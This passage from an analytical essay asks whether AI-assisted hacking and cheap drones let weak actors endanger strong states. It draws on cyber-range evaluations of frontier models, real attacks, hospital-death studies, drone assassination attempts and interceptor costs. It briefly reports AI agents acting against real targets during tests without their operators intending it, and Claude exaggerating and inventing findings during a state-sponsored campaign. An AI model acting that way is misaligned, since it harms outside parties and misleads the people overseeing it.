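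AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. However, only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests are too easy to measure the limits of these models' abilities.

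AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher.

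OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, the first of its models to reach this level. In August, it had said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra still cannot break into everything. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones in tests on real software and hardware, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

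### How a range differs from a defended network

The company network in AISI's first range had no defenders, so a model could set off alarms without anyone responding. The model also started inside the network, so it didn't have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

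Zero Energy was more realistic, but it was still easier to attack than a well-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it had automatic protection but no security team, that some of the usual protections were off, and that the network was small and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models could have done even better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

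Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also believes the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A small actor may therefore have many possible victims even if the best-defended targets remain out of reach.

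### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese government sponsors, had used Anthropic's Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made only a few important decisions in each operation. If human labour were the only limit, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. However, only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check Claude's work because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

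GTG-1002 is a poor example of the weak threatening the strong, since its sponsor is one of the strongest states. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a similar case from August 2026, in which suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to governments, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents have also acted against real targets during tests without their operators intending it.

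The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. But the attackers used old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary hackers could not do, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is likely to increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what attackers want.

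The number of serious attacks does not yet show a large effect from AI. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026. The NCSC had counted 204 the year before. Unless it changed how it counts, serious attacks became rarer while AI models were improving quickly. But the count ended before the rise that autumn and before OpenAI released Astra, so it may be a poor guide to 2027.

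### Can intruders stop a state from functioning?

Of the four ways to kill a state described earlier, the one most relevant to hacking is temporarily stopping its functions. The best-known cases of hacking fall well short of this.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Neither government has admitted responsibility. The worm destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which showed that software could break physical equipment in a guarded plant. But most of the centrifuges survived, even though the attackers had prepared for years to attack this one plant. Iran replaced the broken ones and continued to enrich uranium.

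NotPetya did far more economic damage but was much less precise. In June 2017 it destroyed data on computers in Ukrainian ministries, banks and companies, and spread around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million and spent ten days reinstalling about 45,000 computers. NotPetya also spread to Russian companies, so, like a contagious disease, it could harm the side that released it. Ukraine's government continued to function, even though this was probably the most expensive cyberattack in history and came from a much stronger state.

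Electricity is a more dangerous target because almost every other service depends on it. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating switches by hand. When Russia later wanted to keep Ukrainian cities without power for long periods, it relied mainly on missiles and drones. If hacking could have done this cheaply, Russia would have had good reason to use it.

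An attack in November 2026 disrupted a larger state for longer. Hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people and spends more than any other department. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department took several services offline as a precaution but continued to pay pensions and benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had enabled the attack, but he did not explain whether it had helped human hackers or acted by itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Because the department chose to shut down the services, the disruption is weak evidence of what the attackers could have shut down.

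Attackers with modest skills can sometimes cause physical damage in many places at once. In October 2026, hackers changed the temperature settings of refrigerators in French supermarkets, and three weeks later a second wave of attacks hit several other European countries. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims in the first wave. Tons of food spoiled, at a cost of millions of dollars. In Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again*, a security executive said that the attackers did not need an unknown flaw because the controllers were outdated and connected to the internet. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI.

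Nobody knows who attacked the refrigerators. An analyst quoted in Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* thought the two most plausible culprits were a state demonstrating its abilities and a lone hacker with personal reasons. It is worrying for deterrence that both are plausible. But spoiled food in several hundred shops is much less serious than a national food shortage. To cause a shortage, an attacker would also have to disrupt warehouses, lorries and payment systems, and stop their owners from repairing them.

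### Do people die when services stop?

Hospitals provide the best evidence for the third claim, because delayed treatment can kill and doctors record when patients die. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and the health department estimated the cost at £92 million. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) compared hospital records and found that infected hospitals admitted fewer patients, but found no significant increase in deaths.

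American data show a greater effect. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and this rose to about 4 in 100 among those already admitted when an attack began. Including patients with other insurance would raise the estimated death toll.

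Attributing a particular death to an attack is harder. In 2020, hackers disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after her ambulance had to go to another hospital, but prosecutors could not show that the delay killed her. In 2024, criminals attacked a company that tested blood for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to one patient's death.

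These numbers are small partly because each attack affected only a few hospitals, and others nearby could take the patients. Suppose an attack disrupted every American hospital at once, with half a million patients in them. If each patient's risk of death rose by one percentage point, as in the Medicare data, about 5,000 more people would die. That estimate may be too high because many patients are younger than those in the study, or too low because no unaffected hospital could take them. More people would die than on 11 September 2001, but the American government would still survive.

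Long power cuts could kill more people than attacks on hospitals. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, although it lasted only a day or two. Deaths might rise much faster in a blackout that lasted weeks, because hospital generators would run out of fuel and pumps would stop supplying water. But to keep the power off that long, an attacker would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep getting back in after engineers restored the power. No known cyberattack has caused a blackout of that length across a country.

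People who are old or seriously ill would be the most likely to die in either case. A hacker who shuts down hospitals therefore can't choose whom to kill, as Hobbes's weak man could. The hacker could kill some of a great power's citizens but would have little chance of killing its leaders, who have private doctors and backup electricity.

### What an attacker still needs

Several scholars doubted the danger of cyberwar long before the recent AI results. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, a means to an end and politically motivated, and that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. He classified the known attacks as sabotage, espionage and subversion. In *Cyber-Weapons* (2012), Rid and Peter McBurney added that attacks on well-protected targets need substantial resources, detailed intelligence about the target and time to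 prepare. A weapon designed to exploit the specific features of one power station may be useless against another.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay concluded that hacking slightly increases the advantage of strong states over weak ones. He pointed out that two strong states had apparently used Stuxnet against a weaker one, although people had described it as a new kind of weapon with which weak actors could threaten even the strongest military powers. He also noted that the attack required an organisation few others could match. The attackers needed to know which machines Natanz used and how they behaved, and they reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges beforehand.

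In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton objected to asking whether cyberspace favours attackers in general. She argued that the offence-defence balance in hacking, meaning how much an attacker must spend to overcome the defender's spending, depends on the skills of the two organisations involved. In her view, attackers often succeed because defenders manage their computers badly and because stealing data is simpler than causing precise physical damage. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

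These scholars say an attacker needs organisation, intelligence about the target, and time. AI now supplies part of each, and probably helps most with time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, and the run cost $168. But an attacker may still have to stay hidden for months until the right moment, and working faster does not shorten that wait.

AI can also replace much of an attacking organisation, as GTG-1002 showed. Hiring a thousand skilled hackers would be very expensive and would give the police many possible informants. A thousand AI runs at $168 each would cost $168,000. If only 5 per cent of them succeeded against real networks, the attacker would have access to 50 organisations. A small group could afford this form of Hobbes's "confederacy with others" if it could obtain a suitable model, despite restricted access and the lag of open-weight models. The group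 would also need to get into the networks in the first place and avoid detection, and the $168,000 does not cover either.

Information about the target seems to be the hardest requirement for AI to meet. A model can read manuals quickly and study a network from inside. The Astra models also formed hypotheses about Zero Energy's systems and designed experiments to test them, which suggests that they need less information beforehand than older models did. But the attackers Lindsay describes had to know how physical machines would respond to unusual commands, and some of that information may exist only at the plant or in its engineers' memories. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's industrial range makes this difficulty seem a little smaller, but it had ten attempts there, and the operators of a real power station might change the system or disconnect it after a failed attack.

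To disable a great power, an attacker would have to combine the reach of NotPetya with the physical destruction of Stuxnet. NotPetya spread widely because it treated every computer the same way, while Stuxnet could break centrifuges because its makers designed it for one kind of plant. In the past, an attacker could achieve both only by assigning an expert team to each target. With AI, an attacker might avoid this trade-off by using a separate copy of a model to study each power station and adapt the attack to it. This possibility is the best reason to think the sceptics' conclusions may stop being true, but nobody has shown that current models can do it against real, defended infrastructure.

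The attacks would also have to happen at nearly the same time. Once the first power station failed, operators elsewhere would start disconnecting equipment and looking for intruders, and a small group might lose many of its 50 points of access. Even if it succeeded everywhere, the state would still have soldiers, police and engineers who could restore some services by hand. It seems unlikely that a small group could disable a powerful state for long with the models of 2026, but it could much more plausibly disrupt a hospital system, a port or a government department. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, but ITPro reports that the most likely attackers are Russia, China and other hostile states.

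### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of a weak state that profits from hacking stronger ones. In February 2025, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion in all of 2025. South Korea's central bank puts the North's annual national income at around $30 billion, so the thefts equalled roughly 7 per cent of it. For the United States, $2 billion is less than 0.01 per cent of national income, and many of the victims were private companies outside the United States.

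North Korea's success depends on organisation as well as skill. The government employs several thousand hackers, trains many of them from a young age and has networks abroad for laundering stolen money. It has also failed often. In 2016, hackers linked to North Korea tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank but got only $81 million, because banks blocked or reversed most of the transfers. AI could make such a programme cheaper and allow it to attack more targets. AI could also help poorer groups without a state behind them, but they would find it harder to launder the money.

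Money stolen by hacking can pay for weapons, though the theft itself kills no one and a state can usually tax its citizens to replace what it has lost. A panel of United Nations experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean attacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and reported that the money helped to fund the country's weapons programmes. Hacking has therefore probably made it easier for North Korea to afford the missiles that can reach American cities.

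Disruption comes closer to the ability to kill, and North Korea has caused it on a large scale. The American and British governments blame it for WannaCry, a program that disrupted English hospitals. The program also spread to computers in China, North Korea's most important partner, and a researcher stopped much of its spread within a day by registering an internet address that the program checked. North Korea showed that a poor country could disrupt hospitals in a rich one, but not that it could control the damage.

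The United States has usually been able to identify North Korea as the attacker, so the problem for deterrence is how to respond. American prosecutors have charged several North Korean hackers, but they are unlikely to face trial, and the country was already under heavy sanctions. A military attack would risk nuclear war over stolen money, so the nuclear shield that Narang and Vaddi described may protect North Korea's hackers too. A criminal gang or a poor state without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

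### Can defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it?

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find software flaws first, and once the maker fixes a flaw, nobody can use it against a computer running the corrected version. AISI had several frontier models attack a copy of one of its own systems and reported that all of them found flaws worth fixing. In April 2026, Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the company had found with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra uncovered two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

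Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code, which attackers often cannot see, and one repair can protect millions of users. If defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer left to find. However, attackers may need only one of the remaining flaws to succeed.

Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of them. The figure was low partly because the announcement came soon after the discoveries. Repairs also take time, because someone has to check that each flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who may now receive more reports than they can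 read.

Users must then install the repair, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Suppose attackers used to need ten days after a repair came out to exploit the flaw. An organisation that took 30 days to install the repair was exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same organisation is exposed for 29 days, while one that installs repairs within twelve hours is not exposed. This explains why the NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. Hospitals and power companies may find this difficult because they have to test changes first and often cannot switch equipment off.

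The British government has begun testing frontier models in its own cyber defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how the models perform in practice. This applies to defence as well as attack. Slayton's argument suggests that the results will depend heavily on how well each organisation is run. AI may make a technology company with good engineers safer and a badly managed hospital in the same country easier to attack.

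A powerful state also depends on equipment that nobody can repair with better software. Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of the hacked refrigeration controllers, said that most of the affected systems were older products that it no longer updated. An AI model could find every flaw in them, but the shops would still have to buy new controllers or disconnect the old ones from the internet.

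## Can cheap drones guided by AI kill well-defended leaders or defeat strong states?

A drone can attack one particular person, which brings it closer to Hobbes's literal claim than a disease or a hacked power station. Its pilot can watch through a camera and steer towards his target without needing a footman's access to the king. He may also be far enough away to escape. Hobbes's plotter usually had to come within reach of the guards, and fear of dying there helped protect the king.

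Many drones need little or no AI, however, so the danger from drones and the uplift from AI have to be judged separately.

### How much can a drone do by itself?

Human pilots fly most small attack drones by remote control. Software keeps the drone steady, but the pilot finds the target and steers the drone into it, so each pilot can attack with only one drone at a time. CNAS (2024) reported that humans piloted most of the drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine and that the drones were not widely networked.

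With automatic final guidance, a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. Its use was documented by 2025. After a Ukrainian attack in June 2025, the think tank CEPA reported that Ukraine had already built such guidance into several kinds of short-range strike drone.

Automatic target selection goes further, because the drone searches an area and attacks a target that no person has approved. Israel's Harpy has done a narrow form of this since the 1990s, looking for radar signals and diving at their source. Recognising vehicles or people by sight is much harder. United Nations experts suggested in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya this way, and Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that picks its own targets. No independent public source has confirmed either account.

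Russell's scenario of ten million drones depends on automatic target selection, because three people cannot pilot them all. An attacker who wants to kill a single leader may need only one good pilot. AI therefore seems to matter more for how many people a small group could kill than for whether the group could kill a particular person.

### Drone attacks on leaders

On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, while he spoke at a military parade in Caracas. The explosions injured seven soldiers but not Maduro. A little-known opposition group claimed responsibility. This case is the most like Hobbes's, since the attackers apparently had no state behind them and got a weapon close to a ruler surrounded by his own army. There is no sign that AI played an important part.

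The attack on Mustafa al-Kadhimi, Iraq's prime minister, on 7 November 2021 was more organised. Iraqi officials said that three drones flew towards his home in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone and that guards shot down two. The third hit the house and wounded several of his bodyguards, but he survived. Iraqi security officials blamed Iran-backed militias, which denied it. Again, the attackers needed explosives, a pilot and a place to launch from, and there is no public evidence that they used AI to choose or follow the target.

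We can infer little about the odds from two failures. If each attack had a 30 per cent chance of killing its target, both would still fail about half the time. The attacks do show that a weak actor can get explosives past a ruler's guards, but not that he can kill the ruler.

Strong states have killed leaders with larger drones. In April 2018, a drone from the Saudi-led coalition killed Saleh al-Samad, the political leader of Yemen's Houthi movement, and in 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul. Each attacker had spies, satellites and an air force. No weaker attacker is known to have killed a national leader with a drone.

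In 2026, American officials said the FBI had stopped an attack with explosive drones on a martial-arts event at the White House, according to the Jerusalem Post's *FBI thwarts drone plot targeting White House UFC event, AIPAC-backed officials*. The plotters allegedly wanted to kill "capitalist elites", billionaires or politicians who had received money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby. If this is accurate, people with a political grievance, and not only militias, now consider using drones to attack guarded events. But the plot failed, and planning such an attack is weak evidence that they could have carried it out.

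The second alleged plot came from Iran. In November, *Israel warns US of Iranian plot to attack Trump* (Weiss, 2026) reported that Israeli intelligence had warned the CIA of possible explosive-drone attacks on President Donald Trump and senior officials. Neither the White House nor the CIA confirmed the plot, according to IBTimes UK's *A Plot to Kill Trump From the Sky?*, which adds that Israel's prime minister was pressing Trump to resume the war with Iran at the time. Another reason for doubt is that, according to enikos.gr's *Ισραηλινή προειδοποίηση στον Τραμπ για ιρανική επίθεση με drones σε βάρος του*, Reuters had found in August that American agencies could not verify several earlier Israeli warnings about threats to Trump.

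Even so, the warning reportedly changed how the leaders of the world's strongest state lived. Trump appeared outdoors less often, and several members of his cabinet moved to protected military sites. These restrictions are a real burden, but a rich state can sustain them, and its leaders are still alive and governing.

Assassins with access to drones often use other methods. *Moscow, Kyiv assassins hunt weapons bosses* (Bussey, 2026) describes car bombings, shootings and espionage plots against the executives and engineers who make drones for the war between Russia and Ukraine. Few countries have more drones or better pilots than Russia and Ukraine, yet their agents still use guns and car bombs, so drones have probably not made the older methods of secret machination obsolete.

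### What does killing a leader achieve?

Killing the ruler was the first of the four ways to kill a state. Its effects are hard to measure because people try to kill leaders more often during wars and other crises, when a country may be about to change anyway. The economists Jones and Olken (2007) dealt with this in *Hit or Miss?* by comparing successful assassinations with near misses. Whether an attack kills its target often depends on chance, so countries where the leader survived can show roughly what would have happened in the others had their leaders lived. In 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying.

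Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004 in the archives of three American newspapers. They left out coups, in which the killer wants to take power himself, and plots that the police uncovered before anyone acted. The attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb in 251 of the attempts, and 59 leaders died. Before the attempts, countries where the leader died resembled those where he survived on seven of eight measures, including wealth, war and type of government. They differed in population, but one such difference among eight could easily be chance.

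Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy 13 percentage points more likely than trying and failing to kill him. It also made later leadership changes 19 percentage points more likely to follow lawful procedures. The effect on democracy was still visible after ten years but much weaker after twenty. Killing the leader of a democracy had no measurable effect on its institutions.

The results for war are less certain. Successful assassinations did not seem to start new wars. They made smaller conflicts already under way about 33 percentage points more likely to intensify, and there is weaker evidence that they ended large wars sooner. Both estimates come from few cases, and neither passes all of the study's statistical tests.

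Three-quarters of the attempts failed, so an assassin could not count on even these changes. Jones and Olken find some evidence that failed attempts have small effects in the opposite direction, perhaps because an autocrat who survives punishes his opponents. On average, assassination attempts did little to move a country towards democracy or war.

The finding about democracies fits Spinoza's view that a commonwealth can defend itself without depending on any one member. Autocracies depend more on one man, but even there a change of government does not end the state. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, died at the start of the American and Israeli offensive that began in February 2026. That November, Weiss described an Iranian government that was refusing serious talks without sanctions relief and rebuilding missile factories underground. American forces captured Maduro in a raid on Caracas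 in January 2026, and his vice-president took over. In both cases a strong state removed the leader of a weaker one, and the weaker state survived.

The study covers only attacks on one leader at a time, but a large number of drones might kill a president, his deputy and most of the cabinet in one morning. Nobody can tell from the study how a state would fare after that.

The paper also reports that guns killed the leader in about 30 per cent of the attempts that used them, while explosives did so in only 7 per cent and killed and wounded many more bystanders. It suggests that assassins use bombs anyway because they can set them off from a distance and are less likely to be caught. Small attack drones have the same advantage. A drone can also follow its target, so it may prove deadlier than a hidden bomb, but there have been too few attacks to tell.

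Lone attackers made 59 per cent of the attempts, and they were about as likely as groups to kill the leader. Hobbes's claim about rulers was already partly true before drones. By 2004 a leader's risk of assassination had fallen below 0.3 per cent a year, from almost 1 per cent in the 1910s. At 0.3 per cent a year, someone who rules for ten years has about a 3 per cent chance of being assassinated. If drones raised the yearly risk tenfold, to 3 per cent, that chance would be about 26 per cent.

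The risk of a ruler being killed by a drone would matter to Hobbes's argument even if every state survived. Hobbes thought the fear of death would incline people to peace, and this risk would give that fear to the person who decides on war. But the ruler might instead hide in a bunker and govern more harshly.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched near the bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that 117 drones took part and that each cost between $600 and $1,000, which puts their total cost at $117,000 at most.

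The damage is disputed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that, according to Ukrainian sources, the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed "at least 13" of them. CEPA cites open-source estimates of at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged. It also published an early count from satellite images, which found at least 11 strategic bombers destroyed and one damaged, out of roughly 80 that could fly. The 11 destroyed were about 14 per cent of the force, well below the third that Ukraine claimed. But Russia no longer builds these types of bomber, so losing even 11 is serious.

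AI seems to have played a small part. Ukrainian pilots flew the drones by remote control from outside Russia. CSIS thinks AI probably helped aim the drones, but no one has publicly confirmed this, and CEPA found no direct evidence of it.

The attack depended much more on the state behind it. Preparations took about 18 months, Ukraine's president was closely involved, and agents worked inside Russia and left before the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred people worked on it full time throughout at $2,000 a month each. Their pay would come to $3.6 million, about 30 times the price of the drones. A small group could buy the same drones but would struggle to match the intelligence and planning.

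Some of the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces. A state without nuclear weapons therefore destroyed part of the arsenal of a state with thousands of them, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. This weakens Gallois's idea that the territories of nuclear powers are sanctuaries. The attack hurt Russia badly, but Russia kept its missiles and submarines, and CEPA notes that Russia's position in the peace talks did not change.

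### The Houthis and world shipping

The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. By the summer of 2025 they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk four and killed at least eight sailors. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead, and trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024.

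Cheap aerial drones account for only part of what the Houthis achieved. The Houthis also had ballistic and cruise missiles, and the sinkings depended mostly on missiles, explosive boats and armed men. There is no public evidence that AI was important. The Houthis also hold Yemen's capital, rule most of its population, and receive weapons and training from Iran, so they are not a small group.

The United States bombed the Houthis for about seven weeks in the spring of 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion. The campaign ended with a truce in which the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone. Two months later they sank two more merchant ships. In one sense, a weak actor had outlasted a very strong one. But it did so by making the war more expensive than the Americans thought it was worth, and it never threatened the survival of the United States. The United States could also withdraw,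 unlike Hobbes's strong man, who has to sleep within reach of people who could kill him.

### Have drones made weak states equal to strong ones?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on new weapons at the Pentagon, argues that war has entered an age of "precise mass". In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn use the term to mean the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. Accuracy used to be expensive, so only rich states could hit distant targets reliably. Commercial factories, AI and satellite navigation have made accuracy cheap. An attacker can now send enough accurate weapons that some get through or the defender runs out of interceptors. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz concluded that the United States can no longer rely comfortably on its lead in precision strikes.

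Their most recent evidence comes from the war with Iran. Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. By 2 March 2026, Iran had launched 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates alone. One drone attack in the region killed six American soldiers.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) had argued the opposite in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argue that radar and missiles have improved so much since the 1960s that an aircraft the enemy can detect will probably be lost. Attackers therefore compete with defenders over detection, and winning takes expensive equipment and well-trained people. Drones face the same defences, and buying them does not give a weak state the other equipment and trained people it needs.

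Calcara and colleagues tested this on wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020. Azerbaijan was the stronger side in that war, and it had Turkish drones, advisers and electronic-warfare units. Many commentators credited its victory to drones, but Armenian troops often moved in the open by day without air cover. In the battle that decided the war, fog kept the drones away and about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers had to fight at close range. Armenia did not try to offset its weakness with armed drones. The researchers concluded that drones did not make strong and weak states more equal.

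The two arguments are partly about different weapons. Calcara and colleagues concentrated on drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and warned that their conclusions covered only the drones of the time. Horowitz and Kahn write mainly about weapons cheap enough to lose.

The war in Ukraine has mostly confirmed sceptics' doubts about large drones. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who estimated that Russian defences had a 90 per cent chance of shooting down an American Gray Eagle, a large armed drone. Ukrainian military sources told CEPA that slow long-range attack drones had also become less effective against Russia by 2025. This decline helps explain why Ukraine launched the Spiderweb drones from so close to the bases they attacked.

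Small drones fit the sceptics' argument less well. Both armies in Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers, and Ukrainian officials attribute most Russian casualties to them. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that cheap drones have transformed how armies fight. The Hoover Institution also takes Ukraine as evidence that cheap systems can inflict significant losses on stronger forces when an army uses enough of them. According to a more cautious analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, small drones have been so effective in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air and both lost many of their best armoured units early in the war. An army with a dominant air force might not face the same stalemate.

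Ukraine's survival is also weaker evidence for equality than it looks. It had more than 30 million people, a large arms industry and enormous foreign aid. Drones helped it stop a stronger invader but did not enable it to drive the invader out. In 2024, CNAS attributed this partly to both sides being able to buy the same commercial parts, which let each quickly copy the other's inventions. Tyrrell's objection about allies also applies to drones.

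Large numbers of weapons are also expensive, even when each one is cheap. Russia has said it wants to make up to 1,000 of its version of the Shahed a day. At $35,000 each, a year's production would cost about $12.8 billion, which is more than most countries spend on their armed forces. The United States also copied the Shahed and had its version in service within eighteen months. Horowitz and Kahn accept that precise mass could also help the most powerful countries if they invest in it. When they wrote, the United States was spending less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding such weapons. Iran and Ukraine may therefore have gained their advantage partly because richer states were slow to adopt them.

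Their disagreement with Calcara and colleagues is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. Cheap drones have made it more expensive to attack a medium-sized state that has factories and trained soldiers. There is still no good example of a weak state using them to conquer or destroy a strong one.

### What does it cost to shoot a drone down?

The case for precise mass depends heavily on the cost of defence. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times the price of a $35,000 Shahed. If the Emirates had fired one Patriot at each of the 689 drones, they would have spent about $2.8 billion to stop weapons worth $24 million. They could not have kept this up, because Lockheed Martin made only about 600 of these interceptors in all of 2025. Ukraine's president said defenders in the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than his country had since 2022.

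Defenders have cheaper options. An American Coyote interceptor costs $125,000, which would reduce the cost of intercepting 689 drones to about $86 million, still over three times what the attacker spent. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and it takes two to bring down a Shahed, the defender spends $6,000 to destroy a $35,000 weapon.

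Lasers could cut the cost of a shot even further. Britain's defence ministry estimates that a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. Israel's armed forces received their first Iron Beam laser at the end of 2025. However, the equipment is expensive and has a short range, and cloud or dust weakens the beam. A laser must also stay on one drone for several seconds, so many drones arriving together might overwhelm it.

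Comparing the price of a drone with that of an interceptor can mislead, because the defender is paying to save whatever the drone would have hit. Firing a $4 million missile makes sense if it saves a hospital or a $100 million radar. The comparison matters most in a long war, when the side that spends more on each exchange may run out of interceptors or money first. A very rich defender can keep outspending a poor enemy for a long time.

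The share of drones that get through matters as much as the price of each drone. Horowitz and Kahn say that defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 per cent of a wave of Shaheds. At that rate, an attacker needs an average of five drones for each hit, which cost $175,000 at $35,000 apiece. If better defences stopped 95 per cent, the attacker would need 20 drones, at $700,000. A state could still afford this, but a small group would find it much harder.

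Defending one person is easier than defending a country, since guards have to cover only the few places where he lives and works. A government that can afford only a few drone defense systems will probably put them around its leaders and air bases first. Most citizens would then have less protection than the ruler who decides whether to go to war.

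## Does AI protect the strong more than it arms the weak?

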